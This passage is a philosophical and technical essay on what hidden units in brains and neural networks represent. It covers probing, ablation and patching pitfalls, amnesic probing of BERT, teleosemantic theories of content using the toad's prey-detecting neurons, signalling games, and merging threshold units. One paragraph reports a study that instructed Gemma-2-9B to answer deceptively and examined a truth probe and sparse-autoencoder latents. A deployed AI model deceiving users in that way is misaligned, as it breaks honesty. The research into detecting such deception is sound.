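A contribution measures a unit's effect on one chosen output, but a neuron can send its signal to thousands of others. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, argues that the word "representation" covers both a pattern of firing across many cells (representation as origin) and the pattern of signals that arrives at a single receiving cell (representation as input). A neon sign may represent a drink in the first sense, but it functions as a representation only if someone sees it.

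Edwards imagines a million cells in the visual cortex, of which 73,456 are firing. Researchers might say that this pattern represents a scene, but no single cell receives all of it. A given cell in the temporal lobe might get signals from 6,228 of the active cells, and one in the frontal lobe from 18,992. The pattern where it originates (the representation as origin) therefore gives rise to many different patterns where it is received (representations as input), each with somewhat different content. Inactive cells also matter, because a row of active cells indicates a line only if the cells on either side are inactive.

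A single cell's input and output can represent different things. Suppose that each of 100 cells recognises a different mammal. When a dog appears, all of them may receive signals about its legs, fur and muzzle, but only the dog cell fires, which indicates to later stages that the animal is a dog.

In these terms, a probe trained on a whole layer reads a representation as origin, while each unit in the next layer receives only a representation as input. The distinction also explains how a unit can have several roles, since its signal may combine with different signals at each destination.

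Edwards also concludes, much more controversially, that each conscious perception must belong to an individual neuron, because nothing larger receives a whole pattern at once. This follows only if a perception has to be the input to a single receiver. Someone who thinks perception depends on interactions among many cells would reject that premise, but could still accept the distinction between origin and input.

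### Whether a detector represents anything

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) denies that having the right inputs and effects is enough for a unit to represent something, as we have assumed so far. His job-description challenge is to explain how a supposed representation functions as one in the system. Many theories in neuroscience describe a neuron as representing something because it responds reliably to a stimulus and then influences other neurons. Ramsey argues that such a neuron is only a relay circuit or a causal mediator, and that we could drop all talk of its content without losing any of the explanation.

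Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, reports Ramsey's example of the firing pin in a gun. The pin's movement is evidence that someone has pulled the trigger, so the pin carries information about the trigger. The designer chose the pin because of this reliable connection. But nothing in the gun uses that information, and the pin's job is only to pass the motion on. The example bears on Lehky and Sejnowski's proposal because the pin has something like a receptive field and a projective field, so having both is not enough to make something a representation.

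Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, goes further and argues that nothing could justify calling neurons detectors. A magnetised rod is a metal detector only if someone uses it as one, just as an ant is a worker only as part of a colony. This is a good reason not to call a neuron a detector based on its own properties. But an ant in a colony is a worker, so the comparison alone doesn't show that a neuron in a brain can't be a detector.

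Ganson replies to Ramsey with an experiment that changes the information a state carries but not its causes and effects. Some molluscs close their shells when the light suddenly drops, which often means a predator is near. If they move to a place without predators, their light receptors and muscles work as before, but the reflex now produces only false alarms. Only what the darkness indicates has changed, so the information must have helped to explain why the reflex used to succeed. A gun is different, because it does what its designer intended whenever the firing pin passes the motion on.

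We can apply the same test to the shape-from-shading network by lighting the surfaces from below. The hidden units will follow the same rules as before, but the network should mistake bumps for hollows. It relies on the relation between shading and curvature that held during training, which explains both its earlier success and its new errors.

Ganson's reply shows that information can explain why closing the shell succeeds, which causes alone do not explain. As Ganson acknowledges, this replaces the question of why the shell closes. But the reply doesn't establish which part of the mechanism represents the predator. The nerve that drives the muscle stopped indicating predators at the same moment as the light receptors did, so the test gives the same result for both.

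Ramsey thinks that internal states do meet the challenge when they serve as parts of a model of the world. Facchin argues that these fail too, because some detectors fit even the most demanding description of what such states do. If so, either there are fewer representations than Ramsey thought or the challenge is too strict. Ward (2026) proposes a test for states that direct what a system does. They must help the system reach an outcome under varying conditions, without being tied to any one behaviour. A firing pin would fail this test because it does only one thing.

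### Testing for use

Whichever view is right, a unit can hardly represent something for later stages if they don't respond to it. Ablation and patching test for such a response. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher patches activity from the first prompt into the second. A common score for the effect is

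(patched − original) / (source − original)

where each term is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" and "source" refers to the Eiffel Tower prompt. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the patch reproduced the source's preference completely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the score can also fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot or push the output the opposite way.

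Ablation can miss a unit's role if the network has a backup. Suppose two units are both at 1 and the output is

y = min(1, h1 + h2)

| Test | Measured effect of h1 |
|---|---|
| Ablate h1 alone | 0 |
| Activity times sensitivity | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 |
| Ablate h1 and h2 together | The output falls by 1 |

The output depends entirely on h1 and h2 as a pair, but the first two tests detect no effect from h1 and would detect none from h2.

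A backup unit can also stay inactive until another unit is removed. Suppose h1 = a, h2 = max(0, a − h1) and y = h1 + h2. When a is 1, h1 supplies the whole output and h2 is 0. If we ablate h1, h2 rises to 1 and the output stays the same. To measure what h1 normally contributes, we have to hold h2 at 0 during the ablation, and the output then falls to 0. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

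Transformers also have a residual stream, which carries earlier results past each layer. When Melander and colleagues removed an entire MLP or attention layer from one block of their vision transformer, its performance fell by only about 10 per cent. That drop doesn't measure the layer's share of the computation in the intact model.

### Effects that normal operation lacks

Interventions can also produce effects that never occur in normal operation. Suppose a unit's activity h always lies between 4 and 6, and a later unit computes max(0, 3 − h). The later unit always outputs 0, so it doesn't affect the network's normal behaviour. If we ablate the first unit by setting h to 0, the later unit outputs 3 and may change the network's output. If we instead set h to its average of 5, the later unit still outputs 0.

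Patching a direction can also mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose a layer has three units, a, b and c, and the output is y = b + c. Units a and c are 1 when a certain property is present and 0 otherwise, while b is 0 on every natural input. So c alone determines the output on natural inputs, and a never affects it.

Suppose we patch the direction halfway between a and b, copying its value from an input with the property to one without it. The patch sets both a and b to 0.5, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The output changes only because the direction includes b, while the direction reflects the property only because it includes a. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output, so the combined patch could mislead us into thinking that the property affects the output through this direction.

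This is the dormant-pathway problem that Makelov and colleagues identified. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), another group disputes how common it is in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions produce activity unlike anything that occurs naturally. Its constructed examples show that such activity can activate hidden pathways and still appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

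One way to reduce the risk is to replace activity only with activity from other real inputs. This would have prevented the error with h and its average, but not the error with a and b, because a patch that replaces only part of a layer can still create an unnatural combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the supposed mechanism preserves it, and these results hold on new examples.

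### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined probes with ablation to find out whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction that it used. For a direction w of length 1, the new activity is

h′ = h − (w·h)·w

They repeated this with new probes until none could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from its final layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

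| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
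| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where removing the property did much more damage than removing random directions. It is weaker for grammatical relations, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, which destroys most of the activity whichever directions one chooses. In a second control, the researchers gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to above 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent, so removing grammatical relations must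 have destroyed other information too.

The result for phrases also has limits. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use this information a little when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Their method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the information could remain in a nonlinear form.

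*Probing via Prompting* also found, using a different method, that the properties easiest to read were not always the most important for predicting text. It removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for reading a given property, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. But removing two-thirds of the heads may remove much else besides the property.

### Decodable, but little used

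More recent studies have looked for the same gap in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a truth probe on the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 latents most aligned with the probe's direction and the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only 12 latents appeared on both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

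They then ablated latents in groups of 16. Ablating latents on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random latents. When the researchers chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed, with 12.2 and 8.5 per cent of answers changed. Some difference was to be expected, because they had selected the latents on both lists partly for the model's sensitivity to them.

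Another of their results suggests that the ranking method explains part of the gap. The first list ranked latents by direction alone, regardless of how active they were. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activity, the 16 latents that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. Many of the latents that seemed irrelevant to the model may therefore have been nearly irrelevant to the probe too, because they were rarely active. Concept-Targeted Attribution avoids this problem by starting from the probe's score on actual prompts.

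A probe can also detect something other than what the researcher intended. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a model mentions several candidate answers as it reasons in writing. The researchers replaced its state at layer 20 with one associated with a different candidate. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. A probe that seems to read the model's decision may therefore be reading the answer the model will mention next. The paper describes this result as exploratory and not as proof that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

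Sometimes later stages use information, but only weakly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied models that take speech as input. A probe on a late layer identified features of the speaker's intonation and rhythm more reliably than the models' answers did. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the average for one type of speech, the models' answers shifted in the same direction. Patching in activity from real recordings supported this result. The information could influence the answers, but in normal operation it influenced them too little.

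## How far back along the causal chain a unit's content lies

Even if later stages use a unit, its content could concern any link in the long chain of causes that produces its activity. When a toad sees a worm, light from the worm forms an image on the retina, signals travel along the optic nerve, and neurons in the midbrain fire. The firing carries information about every link. We would normally say that the neurons represent the worm, but we need a reason to choose the worm rather than the image or the light. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Links far from the neurons are distal, and links close to them are proximal.

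Reliability doesn't give us a reason to say that a unit represents a thing rather than the evidence for it. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that any representation varies more reliably with the evidence for a thing than with the thing itself. Suppose we recognise cows only by their looks, their moos and the smell of manure. A horse in a cow costume, with recorded moos and the right smell, would fool us. If reliability alone determined content, our concept of a cow would be about looks, moos and smells.

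### The toad's T5(2) neurons

*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes the circuit behind the standard example, the toad's detection of prey. Three types of retinal ganglion cell, R2, R3 and R4, respond to the image. R2 and R3 feed T5(1) cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain, while R3 and R4 feed TH3 cells elsewhere. T5(1) cells excite T5(2) cells, and TH3 cells inhibit them. The balance of these inputs makes T5(2) cells respond to small, elongated objects moving along their longest axis, as worms do. When T5(2) cells fire, they trigger prey capture.

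We can compare three possible contents by asking when the firing would be a mistake:

| Cause of the firing | "Worm-shaped image on the retina" | "Small elongated object moving lengthwise" | "Prey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible worm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A red earthworm, which tastes bad to toads | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A moving strip of card | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
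| A pattern of light projected onto the retina | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| An electrode in the brain | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Distality matters in the case of the projected light because the cells are right if they represent the image but wrong if they represent an object. The red earthworm and the card raise a different question. Even if we agree that the cells represent the object, we may disagree about whether they represent it as prey or as a small elongated thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls this the vertical problem and insists on keeping it separate from the distality problem, or horizontal problem.

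The main theories answer both questions by appealing to biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A state can then misrepresent by failing to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump.

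### Neander's causal theory

The philosopher Karen Neander applied this idea to the systems that produce representations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the theory is about sensory and perceptual states only. Applied to the toad, it runs as follows:

1. A sensory state represents whatever its producing system has the function of responding to.
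2. A system has the function of responding to something if natural selection favoured ancestral systems for doing so.
3. Selection can favour a response to a property only if ancestral systems were causally sensitive to that property.
4. The toad's visual system is sensitive to size, shape and movement, but not to nutritional value.
5. If selection favoured responding to a proximal link only as a means of responding to a more distal one, the state represents the distal one.

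T5(2) firing therefore means "small elongated object moving lengthwise". Premises 3 and 4 rule out "prey", and premise 5 rules out the retinal image. The toad responds to the image as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

This content suits scientific explanations of how the circuit processes an image. It also allows for mistakes, although a red earthworm doesn't cause one. Frogs have similar prey-catching systems, and one with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

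The main objection, from Peter Schulte, is that premise 5 can place content too far back along the causal chain. Garson describes Schulte's imaginary insect, which turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap only at the red insects. They respond to the redness as a means of responding to the potassium, so by premise 5 their neurons represent potassium, a hidden property. But Neander wanted perception to represent visible properties. Garson replies that this isn't a distality problem, because the redness and the potassium belong to the same insect. He is right, but the objection still stands, and he accepts that Neander must either change the theory or allow hidden contents.

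### Several routes to one object

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball looks about the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. Very different retinal images can likewise make T5(2) cells fire, so no single image is the normal cause of their firing. Schulte also requires the content to be the most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one, which rules out contents like "image 1 or image 2 or image 3". If several causes are equally natural, the most immediate one is the content, so the imaginary toads represent redness and not potassium.

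Garson objects that the naturalness requirement is ad hoc and prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. Dretske began with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. They follow the Earth's magnetic field down to sediment without oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them upward to their deaths, but we can't tell whether this is a mistake, because the magnets may have the function of indicating either oxygen-free water or just the direction of the field. Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to decide between the two, since the bacteria have only one cue.

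Suppose instead that a kangaroo rat detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can also learn to detect them by smell. Because it can keep learning new cues, the list of sensations that trigger its snake representation has no fixed end. No list can therefore give the representation a stable content, but "snake" can. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Barry Loewer's objection that the list is finite because the animal stops learning when it dies. Garson has a good reply, which is that no mechanism ever had the function of responding to that particular list. The mechanism's function was to respond to whatever cues the animal learned.

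Garson recommends adding Dretske's solution to Neander's theory. This works for the kangaroo rat, but it works for the toad only if new cues can come to trigger its T5(2) cells. If the circuit is fixed from birth, the distality problem remains unsolved for the cells used to illustrate it. Schulte's naturalness requirement may be a stipulation, but it applies to fixed circuits.

### The probabilistic theory

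Collier replaces causation with covariation:

1. A state represents C if it has the function of covarying with C.
2. A state can have this function even if C doesn't cause it.
3. T5(2) firing has the function of covarying both with wormlike objects and with prey.

T5(2) firing therefore has two contents, "wormlike" and "prey". Collier considers this an advantage because "wormlike" explains how the circuit sorts images, while "prey" explains why the circuit has its sensitivities and why snapping is an appropriate response. A theory that allows only "wormlike" can't explain why the toad tries to eat what it sees.

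Perception of distance also seems to favour covariation. Ganson argues that some visual cues are statistically related to an object's distance without being caused by it. The probabilistic theory allows these cues to be a basis for representing distance, but Neander's theory does not easily allow this.

The main objection is that covariation gives the cells too many contents. Their firing also covaries with retinal images, with nutritious things and with things that improve the toad's chances of survival. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that accepting all the candidates produces contents that neither scientists nor common sense would recognise. Collier defends the theory by arguing that when it assigns several contents, each serves a different explanatory aim. This works for "wormlike" and "prey", but the retinal image also helps to explain how the circuit works,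 so Collier needs a further reason to exclude it.

### Consumer-based theories

Ruth Millikan's theory looks at the systems that use a representation, which Millikan calls its consumers. For the toad, the argument is:

1. A representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has adapted the two to cooperate.
2. It represents the condition that had to hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that led selection to favour it.
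3. The consumer of T5(2) firing is the prey-capture system, whose function is to provide food.
4. In the past, it provided food only when there was food where the toad snapped.

T5(2) firing therefore means "food there". This appears to solve the distality problem too, since toads can't live on retinal images. One could object that the image was also a condition of success, because a toad can't catch food it doesn't detect. Artiga explains that the theory can exclude the image if we hold the neural signal fixed and ask what else had to be true for the behaviour to succeed. If the T5(2) cells are already firing, changing the image doesn't affect whether the toad gets a meal, but removing the worm does.

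This answers the distality problem well, but it does less to settle which property of the worm the cells represent. Success also required the worm to be small enough to swallow and free of poison, which raises the question of whether "food there" must mean "food that is small and not poisonous". Millikan replies that a representation can be that specific only if its producer has access to information about those conditions, but this makes content depend partly on the producer.

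Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, raises another difficulty. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they like being in this state. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and selection favours the mutation only because this keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore means "no predators here", even if no living kimu could recognise a predator. Pietroski finds this absurd, since the kimu would walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property that causes a representation from the property it represents.

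Neander's theory gives the more useful content if we want to know what the toad's visual system can distinguish, while Millikan's better explains why the toad's behaviour succeeds. Collier's two contents fit these two purposes, but solving the distality problem still requires some further principle.

### What a relay carries information about

T5(2) cells are also relays, because they pass on the results of earlier cells. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied simple relays using games that David Lewis introduced in 1969. In Lewis's games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both benefit if the act suits the state. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, adds an intermediary:

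- In state 1 the sender sends R, and in state 2 the sender sends B.
- On receiving R the intermediary sends Y, and on receiving B the intermediary sends G.
- On receiving Y the receiver does act 1, and on receiving G the receiver does act 2.

All three get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at first, but evolution can produce a successful chain like this one.

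Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give Skyrms's definition of the content of a signal M as a list with one entry for each state S_i:

log2( P(S_i | M) / P(S_i) )

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. Dretske's definition required a signal to make something certain, but Skyrms's covers any change in probability. *The flow of information in signaling games* describes this as a generalisation of the usual philosophical notion of propositional content.

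Suppose both states are equally likely. When the chain works perfectly, Y makes state 1 certain, so its content about the state is (1, −∞). Skyrms applies the measure to acts as well as states, and the formula also works for the sender's signal, R. Y makes R and act 1 certain too, so its content about each is also (1, −∞). The measure therefore gives no reason to say that Y is about the state rather than about R or the act.

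Errors make the links differ, but not in a way that solves the problem. Suppose that the sender and the intermediary each send the wrong signal 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. After Y, the chance that the sender sent R is 0.9. The chance that the world is in state 1 is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

where the second product covers the cases in which two errors cancel out.

| What Y is about | Probabilities after Y | Content of Y |
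|---|---|---|
| The sender's signal (R, B) | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.85, −2.32 |
| The state (1, 2) | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.71, −1.47 |
| The receiver's act (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, −∞ |

Y carries more information about its neighbours in the causal chain than about the world, because each further link adds a chance of error. Buckner's point about cows applies here for the same reason. The firing of a T5(2) cell likewise carries information about the T5(1) cells, the retinal image, the worm and the strike that follows.

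Skyrms's formal measure of information does what he designed it to do, but Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, see a tension between it and the way he talks about signalling networks.

### Functional content

Shea and colleagues accept informational content but define a second kind, functional content, which depends on why the signalling system persists. A signal has functional content only if selection keeps the system at an equilibrium, where neither sender nor receiver can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The receiver must also respond differently to this signal than to at least one other. The signal's content is the state or states in which the receiver's response helps the system persist.

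Shea and colleagues find these states by first working out what payoff each player would get if the receiver ignored all signals and behaved as well as possible. In our chain with errors, the receiver could always do act 1 and be right half the time, so this baseline is 0.5. After Y the receiver does act 1, which gives each player a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The payoff beats the baseline only in state 1, so the functional content of Y is (1, 0), which means "state 1".

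The world is in state 2 on 18 per cent of the occasions when the intermediary sends Y. Y's informational content includes this as a probability of 0.18, but on the functional definition Y is false on those occasions. In an example from Shea and colleagues, a vervet monkey's alarm call can mean "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, provided the system persists because running for the trees helps when there is a snake. If the call also gives some protection against wild dogs, its functional content includes dogs to a lesser degree.

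Functional content seems to pick out the world and not the sender's signal, but the baseline test alone doesn't achieve this. These are all the cases in which the intermediary sends Y:

| State | Sender's signal | Share of cases | Pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 81% | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | R | 9% | 0 |
| 2 | B | 9% | 0 |

When the sender has sent R, the average pay-off is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, which also beats the baseline, so R would pass the test if we counted it as a possible content. Shea and colleagues avoid this by considering only states of the world. The table supports their choice, because once we know the state, the sender's signal makes no difference to the pay-off, while the state matters even when we know the signal. Artiga made the same comparison for the toad.

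For a T5(2) cell, this narrows the content to something about the object, because whether the toad gets a meal depends on the object. It doesn't settle whether the content is "worm", "prey" or "food", since the model starts with a list of states someone has already chosen. Shea and colleagues also don't claim that functional content should replace informational content. A relay can carry information about every link in the causal chain and still have a function that concerns only one of them.

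### Whether training can supply functions

A hidden unit in an artificial network has no evolutionary history, so function-based theories would give it no content if only natural selection could create functions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss this problem using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Swampman behaves like the original but has no history, so standard function-based theories imply that its brain states represent nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

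Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which functions can also come from learning, from design, or from a behaviour persisting because it succeeds. Swampman's brain states would have no settled content at first, but they could acquire it as he learned. This account fits trained networks well. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so a unit often has its present weights because they helped the network perform its task.

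One could object that training isn't selection, because there is no population of networks that reproduce at different rates. Garson has argued that selection doesn't need reproduction, only a process that keeps some things rather than others, as may happen with connections in the brain. His account covers some kinds of learning, but most networks learn by calculating which small change to the weights would reduce the error, not by trying variants and keeping the best. Shea avoids this difficulty by counting learning and design as sources of function in their own right.

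Even if training does supply functions, it doesn't supply one for every property a probe can read. A property may be readable in a layer only because it is a by-product of something useful, just as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

Dretske's solution to the distality problem is harder to apply to networks. It requires the system to keep learning new cues, but the weights of most networks stay fixed once training ends. Loewer's objection about death is stronger for networks, because a network goes on working after its set of cues is fixed. Garson would reply that the unit's function was to respond to whatever cues training recruited. This reply seems reasonable if we count the training process as part of the system, but it isn't obviously reasonable for a finished network.

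### Tokens, text or the world

Landau and Keren apply the distality problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024). Networks with different designs and training data increasingly agree about which inputs are similar as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that this agreement can't show what the networks represent. Two image networks could agree because both represent dogs, or because both represent the pixel patterns that dogs produce. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance agreement. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some agreement about local structure remained.

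Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* whether language models represent facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. The causal chain may begin with Paris, continue through people who write about Paris, and reach the model as a series of tokens. A unit that responds to the name "Paris" could be about the tokens, patterns in what people write, or the city.

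The function-based theories seem at first to favour text. During initial training, a language model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Facts about Paris affect this score only through what the text says, so if the training text kept repeating a falsehood about the city, training would reward the model for predicting that falsehood. Neander's fifth premise also favours text, because a model that tracks facts about Paris does so as a means of predicting text, but it need not track those facts as the goal of its predictions.

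But the content need not be about individual tokens. Othello-GPT, for example, learned from lists of moves. The legal next moves in Othello depend only on the position of the discs and whose turn it is, so different lists that lead to the same position and turn allow the same next moves. For a unit that helps to predict legal moves, the position therefore explains success better than the particular tokens do. This is a position in a game, which need not exist on a physical board.

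The argument for locating a unit's content in the world is that many patterns in people's writing exist because of how the world is. A model that captures how cities relate to each other may predict sentences it has never seen, and the relations between real cities help explain why it succeeds. Williams and colleagues discuss theories that fit this idea, in which content depends on a correspondence between the structure of a system's internal states and the structure of what they represent. These theories offer an alternative to the function-based argument, but correspondence alone has the same weakness as agreement between networks. If the text preserves the relations between cities, the model's internal states will match both the text and the cities.

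Experiments can separate some of these contents. Williams and colleagues report that Harding has turned philosophical criteria for representation into tests for networks. Harding argues that repeatedly removing the directions a probe finds, as in amnesic probing, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a property correlated with it. For example, a probe for truth might instead detect what people commonly write. To tell these apart, we would need to test true statements that people rarely make and false ones that they often repeat. We would also need to check that changing the state changes the model's answers as we would expect if the state encoded truth. Levinstein and Herrmann asked for similar evidence for claims that models have beliefs, and Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions on the models' activity.

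Later training can also change what a unit is about. Suppose a developer takes a model trained on text and rewards it for writing programs that run correctly. A unit that once helped predict what programmers write may now persist because it tracks what the program will do. Similarly, if a model controls a robot and is rewarded when the robot picks up a cup, the reward depends on the cup as the toad's meal depends on the worm. This makes the function-based case for content about the world much stronger.

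## When several discriminations fit into one step

The theories in the last section all presuppose that there is a unit to have the content. A system that reaches the same answers in fewer steps may have no such unit. In the example of the eight objects, A fired for animals and B fired when A and S (barking) fired together. Suppose that A gets its verdict from two earlier units, F for fur and M for moist skin:

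A = F or M

B = A and S

A single unit can do the work of both steps. We give F and M a weight of 1 and S a weight of 2, and let the unit fire when the total reaches 3:

F + M + 2S ≥ 3

| Inputs that are on | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | off |
| Fur or moist skin | 1 | off |
| Fur and moist skin | 2 | off |
| Bark only | 2 | off |
| Bark, with fur or moist skin | 3 | on |
| All three | 4 | on |

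The unit is on in exactly the cases in which B was on.

The method works whenever we combine a threshold unit's output with one new input using "and" or "or". Suppose a unit has only positive weights, fires when its total reaches t, and can never have a total above m. To add "and y", we give y a weight w larger than m − t and raise the threshold to t + w. Without y, the total is at most m, which is below the new threshold, so the unit fires exactly when y is present and the old inputs total at least t. To add "or y", we keep the threshold at t and give y a weight of t. In the dog detector, m is 2 and t is 1, so adding "and y" requires a weight above 1.

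We can repeat this as often as we like, but the weights grow. For the chain

(((x1 or x2) and x3) or x4) and x5 …

the smallest whole-number weights that the method allows are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each is the sum of the previous two. With 20 inputs, the last weight is 6,765 and the total can be as high as 17,710, yet a difference of 1 can decide whether the unit fires. A computer handles this easily. A noisy neuron would often get it wrong, so steps that merge on paper may not merge in a brain.

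Engineers who design circuits from threshold units call this merger the collapse operation, which Lee, Kuo and colleagues (2016) study in *Analytic approaches to the collapse operation and equivalence verification*. In *Disjoint-Support Decomposition and Extraction for Interconnect-Driven Threshold Logic Synthesis*, Chen, Hung and Jiang instead split threshold functions into parts, because this can reduce the wiring.

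### Steps that one threshold unit cannot merge

Suppose that A instead fires for exactly one of fur and moist skin, which makes it an XOR. If a single unit with weights f, m and s and threshold t could replace A and B, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

f + s ≥ t (fur and bark: on)

m + s ≥ t (moist skin and bark: on)

s < t (bark only: off)

f + m + s < t (all three: off)

Adding the two "on" conditions gives f + m + 2s ≥ 2t, and adding the two "off" conditions gives f + m + 2s < 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

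The same obstacle can arise without an XOR. Take a detector for "fur and bark, or moist skin and croak", with threshold t and weights f, s, m and c for fur, barking, moist skin and croaking. It needs f + s ≥ t and m + c ≥ t, but it must stay off for a furry thing that croaks and a moist one that barks, so f + c < t and m + s < t. Adding each pair of inequalities again requires f + m + s + c to be both at least 2t and less than 2t. A threshold unit can always take on new inputs one at a time, but it often can't take on two combinations of inputs.

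Pitkow and Meister give a geometrical reason. A unit that applies some function to a weighted sum responds equally to all inputs with the same sum, so the contour lines of its response are straight. If we plot fur against moist skin for things that bark, the two cases that should turn the XOR detector on lie at opposite corners of a square, and one straight line can't separate them from the other two corners.

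This assumes that the response never falls as the sum rises. A unit that fired only when F + M + 3S was exactly 4 would solve the XOR problem alone. Pitkow and Meister describe neurons' responses as generally S-shaped, and a simple neuron with an S-shaped response could not do this.

### What happens to "animal"

The merged dog detector's firing still carries 3 bits and still implies that the object is an animal, but no unit fires for animals in general any more. The total inside the unit partly reflects the category. It is 3 for the dog, 2 for the toy dog, 1 for the cat, the horse and the frog, and 0 for the rest. The threshold discards these differences. Even the total would be ambiguous for a silent animal with both fur and moist skin, which would score 2 like the toy dog.

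A linear probe on F and M would still detect "animal" with perfect accuracy, because F + M is at least 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else, but it would do so by combining F and M, a step the system skips.

We can distinguish the two systems by intervening on them. In the two-step version, we can switch A on for the toy dog, and B will fire. In the merged version, we can only switch fur or moist skin, so we can't change whether the toy counts as an animal without changing the evidence for it. The two-step version is also easier to revise. If a cat detector and a frog detector both take input from A, connecting a unit for feathers to A changes what counts as an animal for every detector that uses A. Merged detectors would each need their own new connection.

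### Layers and neurons that act linearly

Layers that only form weighted sums always merge, however many there are. If

h = W1·x + b1

y = W2·h + b2

then substitution gives

y = (W2·W1)·x + (W2·b1 + b2)

which is a single layer. For example, one layer might compute x1 + x2 and x3 + x4, and the next might subtract the second sum from the first. A single unit with the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 gives the same result. That unit could equally replace a layer that computed x1 − x3 and x2 − x4, followed by one that added them, so we can't recover the original steps from the merged weights.

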